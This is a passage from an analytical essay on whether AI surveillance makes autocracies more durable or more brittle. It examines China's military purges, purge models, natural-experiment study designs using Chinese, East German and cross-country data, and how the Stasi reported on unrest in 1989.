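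But contest questions are easier to score than many of a ruler's questions, because everybody can see the answers and the forecasters can't arrest the people they are forecasting about. Alexander also lists conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else happens first, as a remaining challenge for AI. Rulers need many such forecasts, such as whether people will riot if the government cuts fuel subsidies. If the ruler keeps the subsidies, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.

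Researchers could test how much censorship weakens AI forecasts by giving the same AI forecasters questions about many countries. They would measure how much the forecasts improve on the historical average for each kind of event, and check whether the improvement is smaller in heavily censored countries. The questions would have to concern events that no censor can hide, such as a devaluation or the fall of a government, because researchers might mistake a censored protest for one that never happened. A smaller improvement would suggest that the problem Yang found in censorship extends to forecasting. If the improvement were just as large, those who argue that AI makes autocracies brittle would have to rely more on the claim that rulers ignore or never receive good forecasts.

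That claim is harder to test from outside, but the timing of a ruler's decisions can help. If public AI forecasts showed a rising risk of unrest, a ruler who heeded similar forecasts might withdraw an unpopular policy or move troops before protests began. If he repeatedly acted only after they began, that would be some evidence for the brittle view, though he might also have seen the warning and decided to take the risk.

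## What do purges of officials and officers reveal?

Purges often happen when there is no public unrest, so they could provide evidence sooner than uprisings do. But a ruler may purge because he has found a plot, because he imagines one, or because he is strong enough to remove rivals who have done nothing wrong. Since 2022, China's leader, Xi Jinping, seems to have removed about 100 senior officers, many of whom he had recently promoted. This seems to fit the brittle view, in which the ruler is suspicious, better than the durable view, in which he is well informed, but there is no public evidence that AI played a part.

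### Why rulers fear their own circle

The political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, or 68 percent, in coups. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure for democracy forced out 30, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

Coups ended a much smaller share of regimes, partly because many coups replace a leader but leave his regime in place. A purge that protects the ruler may therefore not help the regime survive.

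### What each camp expects

If AI helps a ruler watch insiders, he should be able to arrest a few plotters early and leave everyone else alone. Arrests might rise at first, as the software uncovers old secrets. After that, both purges and attempted coups should become rarer, because officers would expect to be caught. But a fall in coups would be weak evidence for this view, since they had already become much less common before modern AI.

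If AI instead makes a ruler more suspicious, or cuts him off from everyone except the few people who run the software, we would expect broad, repeated purges that reach even his recent appointees. We would also expect the replacements to be less competent than the people removed.

Watching insiders is easier than watching a whole population because there are far fewer of them. Taylor Fravel estimates in CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* that China's armed forces have about 176 senior posts. Suppose five of the 176 officers in those posts are plotting, and software correctly flags 95 percent of plotters and clears 95 percent of loyal officers. It will probably flag all five plotters, along with eight or nine loyal officers. Investigators could look into every case, but they could not look into the thousands of false alarms the same software would produce in a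 city of a million.

A ruler who skips the investigation and removes everyone flagged will lose more loyal officers than plotters. If he does this every year and the software's mistakes are independent from year to year, it will have flagged more than a fifth of the loyal officers after five years. The same software could therefore lead to a narrow or a broad purge, depending on whether the ruler checks its results. The software may also be less accurate than this example assumes, because it has few past coup plots to learn from.

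### Purging from strength

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers purge more often when a coup is unlikely to succeed than when they feel threatened, because purging a strong rival is dangerous. For example, when Milton Obote, the president of Uganda, tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, most of the army stayed loyal to Amin, who overthrew Obote in 1971.

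In Sudduth's model, a coup would succeed with probability *p*₁ now and *p*₂ later. A purge of size *c* reduces the later probability to *p*₂ / (1 + *c*). Officers will put up with the purge as long as their chances later will be at least as good as their chances now. The ruler can therefore purge until the two are equal, which happens when

*c* = *p*₂ / *p*₁ − 1

He gains *π*(*p*₂ − *p*₁) from doing so, where *π* is the value of winning a coup as a share of everything at stake. He purges if this gain is greater than what he loses by purging. When *p*₁ is higher than *p*₂, he leaves the officers alone.

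The model does not mention AI, but the table applies it to three invented cases, with *π* at 0.8 and a cost of 0.10.

| Case | Coup succeeds now | Coup succeeds later, without a purge | Gain from purging | What the ruler does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20% | 40% | 0.16 | Purges, which cuts the later chance to 20% |
| AI halves both chances | 10% | 20% | 0.08 | Does not purge |
| AI halves only the present chance | 10% | 40% | 0.24 | Purges harder, which cuts the later chance to 10% |

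The third case could arise if the ruler expects officers to learn how to evade the software. Effective monitoring can make purges either rarer or more severe, depending on how long the ruler thinks his advantage will last. A large purge therefore does not refute the view that AI makes autocracies durable.

Sudduth tested the argument on 438 leaders in 111 autocracies from 1969 to 2003. These leaders purged potential rivals in the military or security forces in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. In their first year, dictators who had taken power in a coup had about three times the odds of purging rivals that other new dictators did. Their coups had just shown that many officers were on their side, so their rivals could not expect much support. Purges were also more likely, and reached higher ranks, when the estimated risk of a coup was below its usual level for the country.

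Those estimates of coup risk come from facts such as the military budget and the leader's time in office. They would miss a plot that only the ruler knew about, so some purges that appear to come from strength may have been responses to real threats. Leaders who had survived a failed coup also had about twice the odds of purging. This fits Sudduth's argument, because a failed coup shows that the ruler is strong, but these leaders could also have purged out of fear.

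### Who gets purged

Later researchers have asked which insiders rulers remove. Goldring and Matthews's examples in *The Logic of Autocratic Purges* include Kim Jong Un, who had his uncle executed, and King Salman of Saudi Arabia, who dismissed his crown prince. In their data on 16 regimes between 1922 and 2020, dictators were more likely to purge people who had been in the ruling group from the beginning. These people had connections throughout the regime and did not owe their positions to the current ruler.

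Laure Bokobza and colleagues studied cabinets in 115 autocracies between 1967 and 2016. After failed coups, rulers mainly removed high-ranking ministers and those in strategic posts, and were more likely to keep loyal ministers and veterans. Rulers could therefore purge selectively without AI, even just after a coup attempt.

These findings suggest that removing an old rival reveals little about AI, since dictators have always done this. A ruler removing people he has just chosen himself is more surprising. Either he knew too little about them when he promoted them, or he has since come to distrust them.

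Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) argue that purging powerful officers can also deter public unrest, because it shows opponents that the regime can identify and remove people it does not want. If so, a purge could lower the crisis rate even if it made the army less effective.

### The purge of China's generals

Xi commands China's armed forces as chairman of the Central Military Commission, which in 2022 consisted of him and six generals. He purged several top commanders in his first years in power. A larger purge became visible in 2023, when he removed the defence minister, Li Shangfu. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) counts 19 senior officers officially purged in 2023 and 2024, and another 15 in 2025.

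In January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the country's top general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. That brought the official total to 36. Lin and colleagues classify another 65 officers as missing or potentially purged because they missed meetings they were expected to attend. The combined total of 101 includes only generals, lieutenant generals and admirals of equivalent rank, up to 20 February 2026, when CSIS (2026) last updated the database.

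The removals continued. In June, six generals lost their seats in the national legislature (Phoebe Zhang, *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive*, 2026). In August, Zhang Youxia and Liu lost their seats on the state's military commission, leaving only Xi and one general on it (AsiaOne, *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*, 2026). The party expelled both men in September. In October it confirmed a record 33 expulsions, including Zhang Youxia's, though not all of those expelled were soldiers (Hürriyet Daily News, *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled*, 2026).

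The official reason is usually corruption. In the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles, investigators found corrupt purchasing dating back to the force's creation in 2015. The charges against Zhang and Liu were more political. The military's newspaper accused them of undermining Xi's authority as chairman, and the party's charges in September included disloyalty, corruption and dereliction of duty, according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026).

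The Chinese Communist Party presents purges as a way to make its rule last. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) names "the Party's self-reform" as one of two ways to escape the historical cycle in which regimes rise and fall. The other is public oversight of the government.

### How analysts disagree

Outside analysts doubt that corruption explains the whole purge. Thomas Christensen, writing in the CSIS collection, calls the corruption charge against Zhang a red herring, because anyone near the top of the Chinese military has at least witnessed and tolerated bribery. He thinks Xi saw Zhang either as a political threat or as disloyal because Zhang had made too little progress towards Xi's military goals. Fravel believes the depth of the purge suggests that Xi was dissatisfied with the officers' performance. Others suspect that Xi is preparing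 to extend his rule at the party congress in 2027.

John Culver, another contributor, compares the purge to the one after the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Some senior officers had at first resisted using the army against the protesters. Over the next three years, rival factions replaced six of the seven regional commanders, and the military commission shrank from ten members to four. Culver expects Xi's purge to weaken the army for a few years but make it more likely to obey in a similar uprising. If he is right, the purge will make the regime less likely to collapse in a crisis, as the durable view predicts, though AI would not be the reason.

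The purge has probably made China's military somewhat less competent. Lin and colleagues note that China launched large exercises around Taiwan within four days of what it considered provocations in 2024, but took 19 and 12 days in 2025. Joint exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six. However, politics could also explain the delays, and China's overall military activity in the region increased. Suyash Desai found that the number of exercises near the Indian border stayed about the same, although their quality may have changed.

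Joel Wuthnow expects the replacements to be younger officers with better technical training, who could eventually make the army stronger. But he and Christensen worry that the new generals will be less willing to contradict Xi. If Zhang fell because he gave a realistic account of the army's weaknesses, his successors have a strong reason to report only good news. Better surveillance would not solve this problem, and could make it worse if officers feared that software would flag any sign of doubt.

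### Did AI play a part?

None of these analysts attributes the purge to AI monitoring, and the official charges omit how investigators obtained their evidence. Corruption inquiries can begin with a tip-off, an audit or a confession from an officer already in custody.

The best-documented use of AI against Chinese officials has targeted much less powerful people. In 2019 the South China Morning Post described a system called Zero Trust, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences had developed with the party's disciplinary bodies. It compared records from more than 150 government databases to find signs of misconduct, such as suspicious property transfers, and had caught 8,721 officials since 2012. Most of them kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment.

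The trial covered only about 1 percent of the country's area, and several local governments in Hunan Province had switched the system off. Officials were uncomfortable with it. It also gave poor explanations for why it had flagged someone, so human investigators still had to find the proof. The trial supports the durable camp's claim that software can find misconduct by insiders, but it also shows that insiders may be able to stop a ruler from using such software.

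The party's disciplinary bodies say they have punished 7.9 million people since 2012, so they evidently do not need AI to investigate officials on a huge scale. They may have used AI much more since the trial, but no public evidence shows what share of cases began with a software alert.

China's military purge suggests that Xi lacked good early warning. Corruption in the Rocket Force had gone on for about eight years before the current purge began. By February 2026, Xi had purged or possibly purged 29 of the 35 officers he had promoted to full general or admiral since 2020. A ruler with accurate information about his officers should have chosen better. Xi may instead have known about the corruption and tolerated it until he wanted those officers gone, in which case new information would not have prompted the purge.

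### How to score a purge

An observer could compare purges in different countries by recording five things about each purge. The table shows what we would expect under each of the two views, and what Lin and colleagues and Fravel found in China.

| Measure | Well-informed ruler | Suspicious ruler | China, 2022 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth: share of senior posts affected | Small | Large | About 52% of 176 posts, including potential purges |
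| Repetition: waves of removals, or several from the same post | One wave, then few | Wave after wave | Official purges every year from 2023; all four past Rocket Force commanders |
| Closeness: family, career or personal ties to the ruler | Few close allies, unless they were plotting | Many close allies | Included Zhang Youxia, whose family had long been close to Xi's |
| Time since appointment | Mostly people whom earlier leaders appointed | Many of the ruler's own recent choices | 29 of the 35 officers promoted to the top rank since 2020 |
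| Quality of replacements | As experienced as those they replace | Less experienced, or posts left empty | 11 of 52 key posts filled, 23 with acting leaders, at least 12 vacant |

China is closer to the suspicious ruler on all five measures. But the measures are not independent, because a purge that removes most of the top commanders will inevitably include recent appointees and leave inexperienced people in charge. The purge of 1989 to 1992 was also broad and took place without AI. A high score therefore indicates suspicion or conflict at the top, and only a comparison with similar regimes that use less AI could show whether AI contributed.

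Time since appointment and the quality of replacements are probably the most useful measures. A confident ruler might carry out a broad purge of a corrupt army he had inherited, but he should then be able to choose successors he can keep. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that in August 2026 newly promoted generals held some key commands, while acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts. If Xi also purges the new generals within a few years, that would be better evidence of continuing suspicion than the size of the first purge.

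Observers also have to separate purges from ordinary personnel changes. Baturo and Olar warn that existing measures may fail to distinguish purges from reshuffles, and that it is not always clear whether a new job is a reward or a punishment. For each measure, researchers should compare the purge with the country's usual rate of retirements and transfers.

### Missing generals and delayed announcements

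Secrecy can change these scores a lot. Counting only the 36 official purges in China reduces the share of the 176 senior posts affected from half to at most about a fifth. But counting every missing officer could exaggerate the purge. Wang Qiang, who led the Central Theater Command, disappeared and then reappeared before Xi replaced him. Dong Jun, the defence minister, seems to have come under investigation but was still in office in February. Researchers should report both totals and revise them as officers reappear or the authorities announce their punishment.

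The most secretive regimes may be missing from the data. Sudduth excluded North Korea and nine other countries because there was too little information to identify purges. If AI monitoring is most advanced in states that publish the least, studies of purges will miss the cases that matter most.

Late announcements make it hard to judge whether a ruler acted early. Chinese authorities announced the investigation of Zhang Youxia in January 2026 but did not expel him until September, so a researcher who used the expulsion date would place the purge eight months too late. Investigations can take up to a year, and the party's Central Committee has to review cases against its own members, so several expulsions may be announced at once even if the removals were spread over many months. Even an arrest date does not show whether the ruler acted early, because outsiders rarely know when a plot began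 or whether there was one.

Corruption charges hide a ruler's motives because they can be true without being the reason for a purge. If nearly every general has taken or tolerated bribes, bribery does not explain why Xi removed some and kept others. Software that searches financial records could worsen this problem by finding an offence for almost anyone the ruler already wanted to remove. The purge would then look like the result of better detection. Researchers could test for this by comparing officers with similar evidence against them. If those with ties to the ruler's rivals lost their jobs much more often, he was probably using the software to justify a political purge.

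## How can the effect of AI be separated from everything else?

Comparing districts within one country can partly separate the effect of surveillance from other causes. In China, surveillance systems led to more political arrests, and in East Germany, heavier spying left people less trusting and poorer. Neither result shows whether AI helps a regime survive. Comparisons between countries are hard to interpret because threatened governments buy AI and weapons at the same time. A better test would compare how cities with and without working AI systems respond to the same national shock.

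### What counts as using AI?

Frantz and colleagues combined six expert ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that scores governments, but none of the ratings isolates AI. North Korea has the highest combined score of any autocracy, although few of its citizens can use the internet. Eritrea and Tajikistan score higher than their technical capacity would suggest, probably because shutting down the internet takes little skill. Using only the rating for social media monitoring would not help much, because governments that monitor a lot also tend to censor and shut down the internet a lot. This makes it hard to tell from the data which of these matters.

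More recent figures have the same limitation. Feldstein and Joshi, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, report that the average digital repression score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. The number of countries above the mean rose from 86 to 91. Scores went up in autocracies such as China and Myanmar, but also in the United States, Argentina and Italy.

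The average score is more informative than the number of countries above it. If five countries score 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9, the mean is 3 and only one country is above it. If the most repressive country's score then falls from 9 to 3, the mean falls to 1.8 and three countries are above it, although no government has become more repressive. Feldstein and Joshi consider AI a big factor in the recent rise, since only a few repressive states used it much in 2021. But more frequent internet shutdowns could also have raised the scores. The figures show that digital repression is spreading, but not how much AI contributed or whether it made any regime safer.

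Purchase records at least identify the technology. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, began with 1,300 sources from an earlier Carnegie survey and could confirm an AI trade deal in only 313 of them. They then searched company websites and news reports and compiled a list of 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. The list includes a Huawei "safe city" project in Laos, but also a German firm's security equipment for the bridge between Hong Kong and Macau. They know the value of only about 5 percent of the deals, so a small contract usually counts as much as a large one.

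A purchase also does not show that anyone used the system. Local governments in Hunan switched off software meant to catch corrupt officials, but it would still appear in a list of contracts. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate what their products can do. Governments do too, because people who believe the cameras work may stay home from protests even if the cameras don't work. Carrozza and colleagues see a gap between the technology's promised results and its observable ones.

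Counting unused systems makes AI look less effective than it is. If a working system would lower a regime's yearly collapse risk by 2 percentage points, but only half the buyers got theirs to work, the average buyer's risk would fall by 1 point. A better measure would separately record what a government bought, whether it worked and how often the police used it. Maintenance contracts, photographs of streets and court files that mention face matches could help.

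### Finding a fair comparison

Researchers cannot give surveillance systems to some dictators and withhold them from others, so they look for natural experiments. In these, circumstances outside the researchers' control expose some places to a cause but leave similar places unexposed.

| Design | What it holds constant | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Installation in stages | Lasting differences between districts, and events that affect them all equally | Police start where they expect trouble, or protesters move next door |
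| Borders between areas with different surveillance | Much of the history, culture and economy that neighbours share | Other policies also change at the border, or people move across it |
| Imports by other countries | Lasting differences between countries, if researchers follow each one over time | Governments buy when they feel threatened, and buy other things too |
| Sudden loss of a tool | The place and its people, just before and just after | Sanctions also hurt the economy, or the police switch to another tool |

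### Installation in stages

When a government installs a system in some districts before others, researchers can compare how much each group changed:

effect = (after − before, with the system) − (after − before, without it)

If protests fall from 100 to 80 a year in districts with the system and from 100 to 90 in the rest, the estimated effect is 10 fewer protests a year. This estimate is right only if protests would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the system.

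Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, applied this design to China's Golden Shield, a national police surveillance project that began in 1998. Its first phase connected population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafes and stations. If someone blacklisted for petitioning the government booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later.

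Counties in the early prefectures then increased their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 11.6 percent more than the others did. A second method, which allows for each county's spending the year before, gives a difference of 3.6 percent. The true effect should lie between these two estimates if either method's assumptions are correct. These budgets exclude most of the cost of the Golden Shield, so digital surveillance did not save the police money.

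Surveillance may have saved local governments money on public services. Xu found that spending on welfare, education and agriculture grew more slowly in the counties that had surveillance early, and that this shortfall was about 60 percent larger than the extra spending on security. Xu argues that a government that cannot tell its radical opponents from its moderate ones has to buy general goodwill with public services, but that once it can identify the radicals, arresting them is cheaper. Supporters of the durable view can cite this as evidence that surveillance gives rulers useful information. But citizens who receive less from the state may also become angrier, as the brittle view would predict, and Xu did not measure their opinions.

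The second phase added street cameras, which 660 pilot counties received in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted political prisoners in about 2,860 counties from 2006 to 2017, using a database kept by a US government commission. The cameras led to about 0.095 more prisoners per county each year, compared with an average of 0.13 across all counties. That is roughly one extra prisoner per county every ten years, or 63 a year across the pilot counties. When Xu excluded Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest, the estimate was similar, but a second method gave a figure less than half as large.

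Before the cameras arrived, arrests followed nearly the same trend in the last and largest wave of pilot counties as in the other counties, which supports the view that the cameras led to more arrests. However, the pilot counties' output of grain and oil crops also grew more slowly afterwards. Xu attributes this to reduced government support for farming, but the pilot counties may have been urbanising faster, in which case they might have had more political arrests even without cameras.

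By 2017, the gap in arrests had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have caught most of the dissidents, or that the others had learned to hide. The comparison counties may also have installed cameras by then, since China was running several other camera programmes. The first explanation would support the view that AI makes autocracies durable, and the second the view that it makes them brittle. The third would support neither. Arrests alone cannot show which explanation is right, or how many of the people arrested were a threat to anyone. Much of the system was also built before modern AI, which the police added later.

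Newer work supports the idea that surveillance loses some of its effect. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) studied two Chinese pilot projects that happened to coincide with national social surveys. Citizens complied with the authorities significantly more at first, but the effect faded as they grew used to being watched and reconsidered the risk of disobeying. Adding more surveillance did not restore it. The study concerns routine compliance, not rebellion, but it suggests that results from a system's first year or two may overstate its lasting effect.

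Fading effects can also distort the estimates. Suppose a surveillance system cuts protests in a city from 100 to 90 a year, but the number later returns to 100. If a second city installs the system just as the effect wears off in the first, protests will fall by 10 in the second city and rise by 10 in the first. A researcher who used the first city for comparison would report a fall of 20, twice the true effect. Comparing only with cities that have not yet installed the system avoids this error.

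Protesters may also move away from cameras. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street photographs from China and matched them with 136,330 protests. In the most heavily monitored places, cameras reduced protest within 200 metres, but some protests may have moved to areas 200 to 400 metres away. The number of cameras in a city had no reliable effect on its total number of protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Beraja and colleagues found a similar combination in their earlier study of Chinese police. The new result is a correlation, and cities that buy facial recognition may differ in other ways, but it suggests that studies which count only cameras will miss much of what AI does.

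*Crime and Video Surveillance* describes a similar problem in Ecuador, where police cameras reduced crime by about 12 percent overall. That total combines a decrease in the areas under surveillance with an increase elsewhere. Comparing streets with cameras to neighboring streets could therefore overstate the benefit, because any crime that moves to the neighboring streets adds to their total.

Researchers can also study cities that have more cameras for reasons unrelated to unrest. *Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses one such reason, which is that some Chinese cities already had camera manufacturers. Crime fell more steeply between 2014 and 2019 in cities with more cameras. An earlier version by Feng, Ma and colleagues also linked surveillance to greater satisfaction with the government. Safer streets may have won real support, or people under surveillance may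 be more careful about what they tell interviewers. The method also assumes that a camera industry affects crime only through the number of cameras, but electronics factories bring jobs, which could also reduce crime.

### Spying on either side of a border

East Germany provides the cleanest comparison, though informers did the surveillance there, not software. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. The Stasi's district offices decided for themselves how heavily to spy, while nearly all other policy came from the central government in East Berlin. Informers made up between 0.12 and 1.03 percent of a county's population in the 1980s.

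The share of informers differed by an average of 0.149 percentage points between neighbouring counties in different districts, and by 0.121 points between neighbouring counties in the same district. Most of the variation between neighbours was therefore unrelated to the district border. To isolate the part that was related, Lichter and colleagues predicted each county's share of informers from the average share in the rest of its district. They then grouped people by where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell and followed them.

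An increase of one standard deviation in the share of informers, or about 0.14 percentage points, had these effects after reunification:

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of people in work | €84 lower |
| Share of time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Probability of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |

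The researchers checked whether the more heavily spied-on counties already differed from the others in the 1920s and 1930s. They found no significant differences in voter turnout, unemployment or self-employment. East Germans also could not easily move to a county with fewer informers, because the state allocated housing.

The design would be less convincing in China, where county governments control much of their own spending, so two neighbouring counties may differ in welfare and policing as well as in surveillance. The results also may not apply to AI, since surveillance by camera does not involve a friend betraying a confidence, as informing does.

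The study cannot show whether spying made the regime safer, even in East Germany. People who distrust each other may find it harder to organise, but a weaker economy gives them more to complain about. In 1989 the regime fell in every county at once, including those with the most informers.

### Imports of surveillance AI

Only a comparison between countries can include regimes that fell as well as regimes that survived. Beraja, Kao and colleagues counted 250 AI export deals by China and 215 by the United States. In autocracies and weak democracies, the probability of a deal with China rose by about 7 to 10 percentage points in years when unrest was one standard deviation higher, but not in the years before or after. Established democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did purchases from the United States.

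They then found that only one of the 21 countries that had imported more than the median amount of Chinese AI during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the other 23. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

Even with a larger sample, this would not be a test of collapse. The count leaves out autocracies that were replaced by other autocracies, and it includes weak democracies, which may become more democratic without any autocracy falling. Because the comparison includes only imports made during unrest, the low-import group mixes governments that bought little AI with governments that had little unrest.

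The biggest obstacle to isolating AI's effect is that these governments also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest. Election quality declined in countries that imported more AI at such times, but Beraja, Kao and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline. They think the imports and the decline may both result from a ruler's decision to tighten control. If such a regime survives, the cause could be the software, the weapons or the arrest of opposition leaders.

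Researchers would need something that makes AI easier to get without strengthening the ruler in other ways. Chinese aid is a poor choice because countries that received more of it were no more likely to import Chinese AI, and because aid can help a ruler survive in ways unrelated to AI.

### What happens when a tool stops working

A sudden loss of surveillance can provide a fairer test than a purchase, because a government chooses when to buy surveillance but seldom when to lose it. If a server fails or a supplier withdraws for reasons unrelated to local politics, researchers can compare the affected cities with others whose systems still work. Iran's loss of phone tracking in January 2026 would not provide such a test, because the government itself cut off the phones in response to the uprising.

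Company bans on selling surveillance AI are a weaker test of its effect than they appear. Three of the 23 American firms in the export data have restricted such sales, starting with Microsoft in 2018 and followed by IBM and Google. But customers can keep using the systems they already have, and a ruler can buy from a Chinese supplier instead. Even before 2018, American firms sold surveillance AI mainly to established democracies, so the bans probably blocked few purchases that autocracies were about to make.

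Sanctions can stop updates and spare parts for surveillance cameras, but they also raise prices and put people out of work. A rise in protest afterwards might have little to do with broken cameras. Researchers could compare cities that depended on the sanctioned supplier with cities in the same country that used another one, since both would suffer the same economic damage.

Outages avoid that problem but are usually short. In a city with two protests a month, a three-day period has an average of only 0.2 protests. Even if losing the system doubled the rate of protest, researchers would need nearly 60 three-day outages to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase.

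Outages could still help explain why surveillance works. If protests increase only when the public learns that the cameras are down, fear of being watched was keeping people at home. If they also increase during secret outages, the police must have been using the system to stop protests before they began. A surge in protests after a publicised failure would support Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that obedience depends on a bluff.

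### Why local results do not add up to a national one

All of a country's districts share one regime, so if it falls, it falls in districts with and without AI. Comparing districts can show whether AI reduces protests or increases arrests, but it cannot directly measure AI's effect on collapse.

Local studies also miss effects that reach the whole country. If news of arrests in 50 cities frightens people everywhere, protest will fall in the comparison cities too, and the study will understate AI's effect. If protesters travel to cities without AI, the study will overstate the effect. Comparing the whole country before and after AI was introduced can't separate its effect from that of other changes made at the same time. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State* (Deng, Demes and Chen) describes how mass surveillance in China expanded while Xi was also tightening control of civil society, the media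 and the internet.

Comparing countries brings back the problem that stronger regimes may buy more AI. Suppose half of all autocracies are strong, with a collapse risk of 2 percent a year, and half are weak, with a risk of 6 percent. Suppose also that AI has no effect on this risk, but 80 percent of the strong regimes buy it and only 20 percent of the weak ones do. The average risk is then 2.8 percent among buyers and 5.2 percent among the rest, so AI seems to cut the risk nearly in half. Comparing strong regimes only with other strong regimes would remove this false effect, but researchers would have to measure strength without using survival as evidence of it.

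Isolating the effect of AI also requires estimating what a ruler would have done without it. Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues (2023), in *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, argue against treating digital technology as an independent cause, because rulers adopt it to pursue aims they already had. A government that could not buy face recognition might hire more police or recruit more informers. The effect of AI is therefore the difference between what the ruler achieves with it and what the next-best option would have achieved, which could be small even if the technology works well.

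### A study that could separate the two views

The best feasible study would cover cities in several dozen autocracies that are installing AI surveillance in stages. It would start from national shocks, such as a currency collapse, that affect every city at about the same time, so that cities where surveillance prevents protest stay in the data. The researchers would classify each shock as mild or severe before looking at what followed.

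Researchers would compare cities where an AI system was already working with cities in the same country that had ordered it but were still waiting. Both groups face the same ruler, army and shock. Because the leaders of the waiting cities also wanted the system, those cities are a better comparison than ones whose leaders never did.

Since cities cannot have separate regime collapses, the main outcome would be whether the authorities lost control of a city within a month. Loss of control would need a strict definition, such as the police abandoning the city centre for a day or protesters occupying the main government building. Such events are harder to censor than small protests.

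The figures in the table are invented, but the differences between the rows are what each view should predict.

| Cities | Protests after a mild shock, per 100 cities | Authorities lose control after a severe shock, per 100 cities |
|---|---|---|
| Still waiting for the system | 20 | 10 |
| System working, if AI makes regimes durable | 12 | 5 |
| System working, if AI makes regimes brittle | 8 | 15 |
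| System working, if AI stops only minor protests | 12 | 10 |

The second column hardly helps distinguish the views, because they all predict fewer protests after a mild shock. Outcomes after severe shocks can distinguish them, because the durable view predicts fewer losses of control and the brittle view predicts more. The last row would match a milder version of the brittle view, in which AI prevents small crises but has no effect on large ones. If hidden anger is building up, the results should also get worse the longer a system has been running.

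Detecting the durable pattern would take about 430 cities in each group, and detecting the brittle one about 680. If each severe shock affected ten cities with a working system and ten still waiting for one, the study would need between 43 and 68 severe shocks. Thirty countries with one such shock every five years would have that many in 7 to 11 years. It would take longer if unrest spread from city to city, because the cities' outcomes would not be independent. Few countries will have ten cities waiting for long, so researchers should also use records of earlier installations.

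The order of installation could still bias the comparison if governments start with their most restless or best-run cities. Researchers should prefer countries where delivery dates or a fixed schedule set the order, and check that the cities being compared had similar unrest beforehand. They should also record when each city received extra police or weapons. If cities that got only these additions did just as well, AI probably contributed little.

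Capital cities need separate treatment, because governments usually equip them with AI first and losing one can end the regime. The study would also provide little evidence about coups. To find out whether AI prevents them, researchers would have to know which officers a ruler was watching and what he learned from the software, and governments keep both secret.

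## Why might some of these tests be settled only afterwards?

Much of the evidence that would separate the two views is in secret government files, which researchers rarely see unless the regime falls. East Germany's 1989 revolution surprised foreign experts and most East Germans, but the archives later showed that the Stasi had followed the growing discontent closely. Once people know how a regime ended, however, either camp can interpret the ending to fit its view. Both can guard against this by writing down their predictions beforehand.

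### Who saw 1989 coming?

In 1979, the American political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick insisted that communist systems could not change from within. When Poland's rulers struck a deal with the opposition in April 1989, the historian Timothy Garton Ash observed that almost nobody had imagined the two sides could come together so quickly. *Now out of Never* cites both. The experts' reasoning may still have been sound. Aron argues in *Everything You Think You Know About the Collapse of the Soviet Union* that expecting the Soviet Union to survive looks just as rational twenty years later, because it had coped with far greater calamities before.

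Ordinary Germans were unsure too. German History in Documents and Images, a collection of historical sources, includes a survey that asked West Germans whether they expected a united Germany in the foreseeable future. In 1983, 7 percent said yes and 60 percent said no. In 1989, 23 percent said yes, 33 percent said no and 44 percent were unsure. The survey is an imperfect measure of whether people expected the East German regime to fall, since they could expect that without expecting reunification, but it recorded their opinions before they knew the outcome.

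Kuran had to rely on what East Germans remembered expecting. At his request, the Allensbach Institute, a West German polling organisation, added a question to a survey in February and March 1990. About three-quarters of the East Germans it interviewed said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise, and only about one in twenty said they had expected it. The true share who foresaw it was probably smaller because of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to remember having thought it more likely than they did.

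The protesters may have been more confident than everyone else. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp concluded from other surveys in 1990 that they had overestimated their chances of success, but the political scientist Susanne Lohmann considers those data inadequate. More interviews would not settle the matter now, because people who marched and won may remember being more confident than they were.

*The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (Kuran, 1995) argues that revolutions will inevitably continue to surprise people. Almost any revolution is consistent with this theory, but it would be in doubt if outsiders began to forecast revolutions accurately. Only dated forecasts could show that they had.

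### What the Stasi told the leaders

The Stasi began reporting regularly to East Germany's leaders after an uprising in June 1953. In *Herbst ’89 im Blick der Stasi*, Münkel (2024) counts 239 domestic reports for them in 1989. Erich Honecker, who led the country until his colleagues removed him on 18 October, received 50. His handwritten marks show that he looked at them, but not how seriously he took them. Egon Krenz, who oversaw security and then replaced Honecker, received 94.

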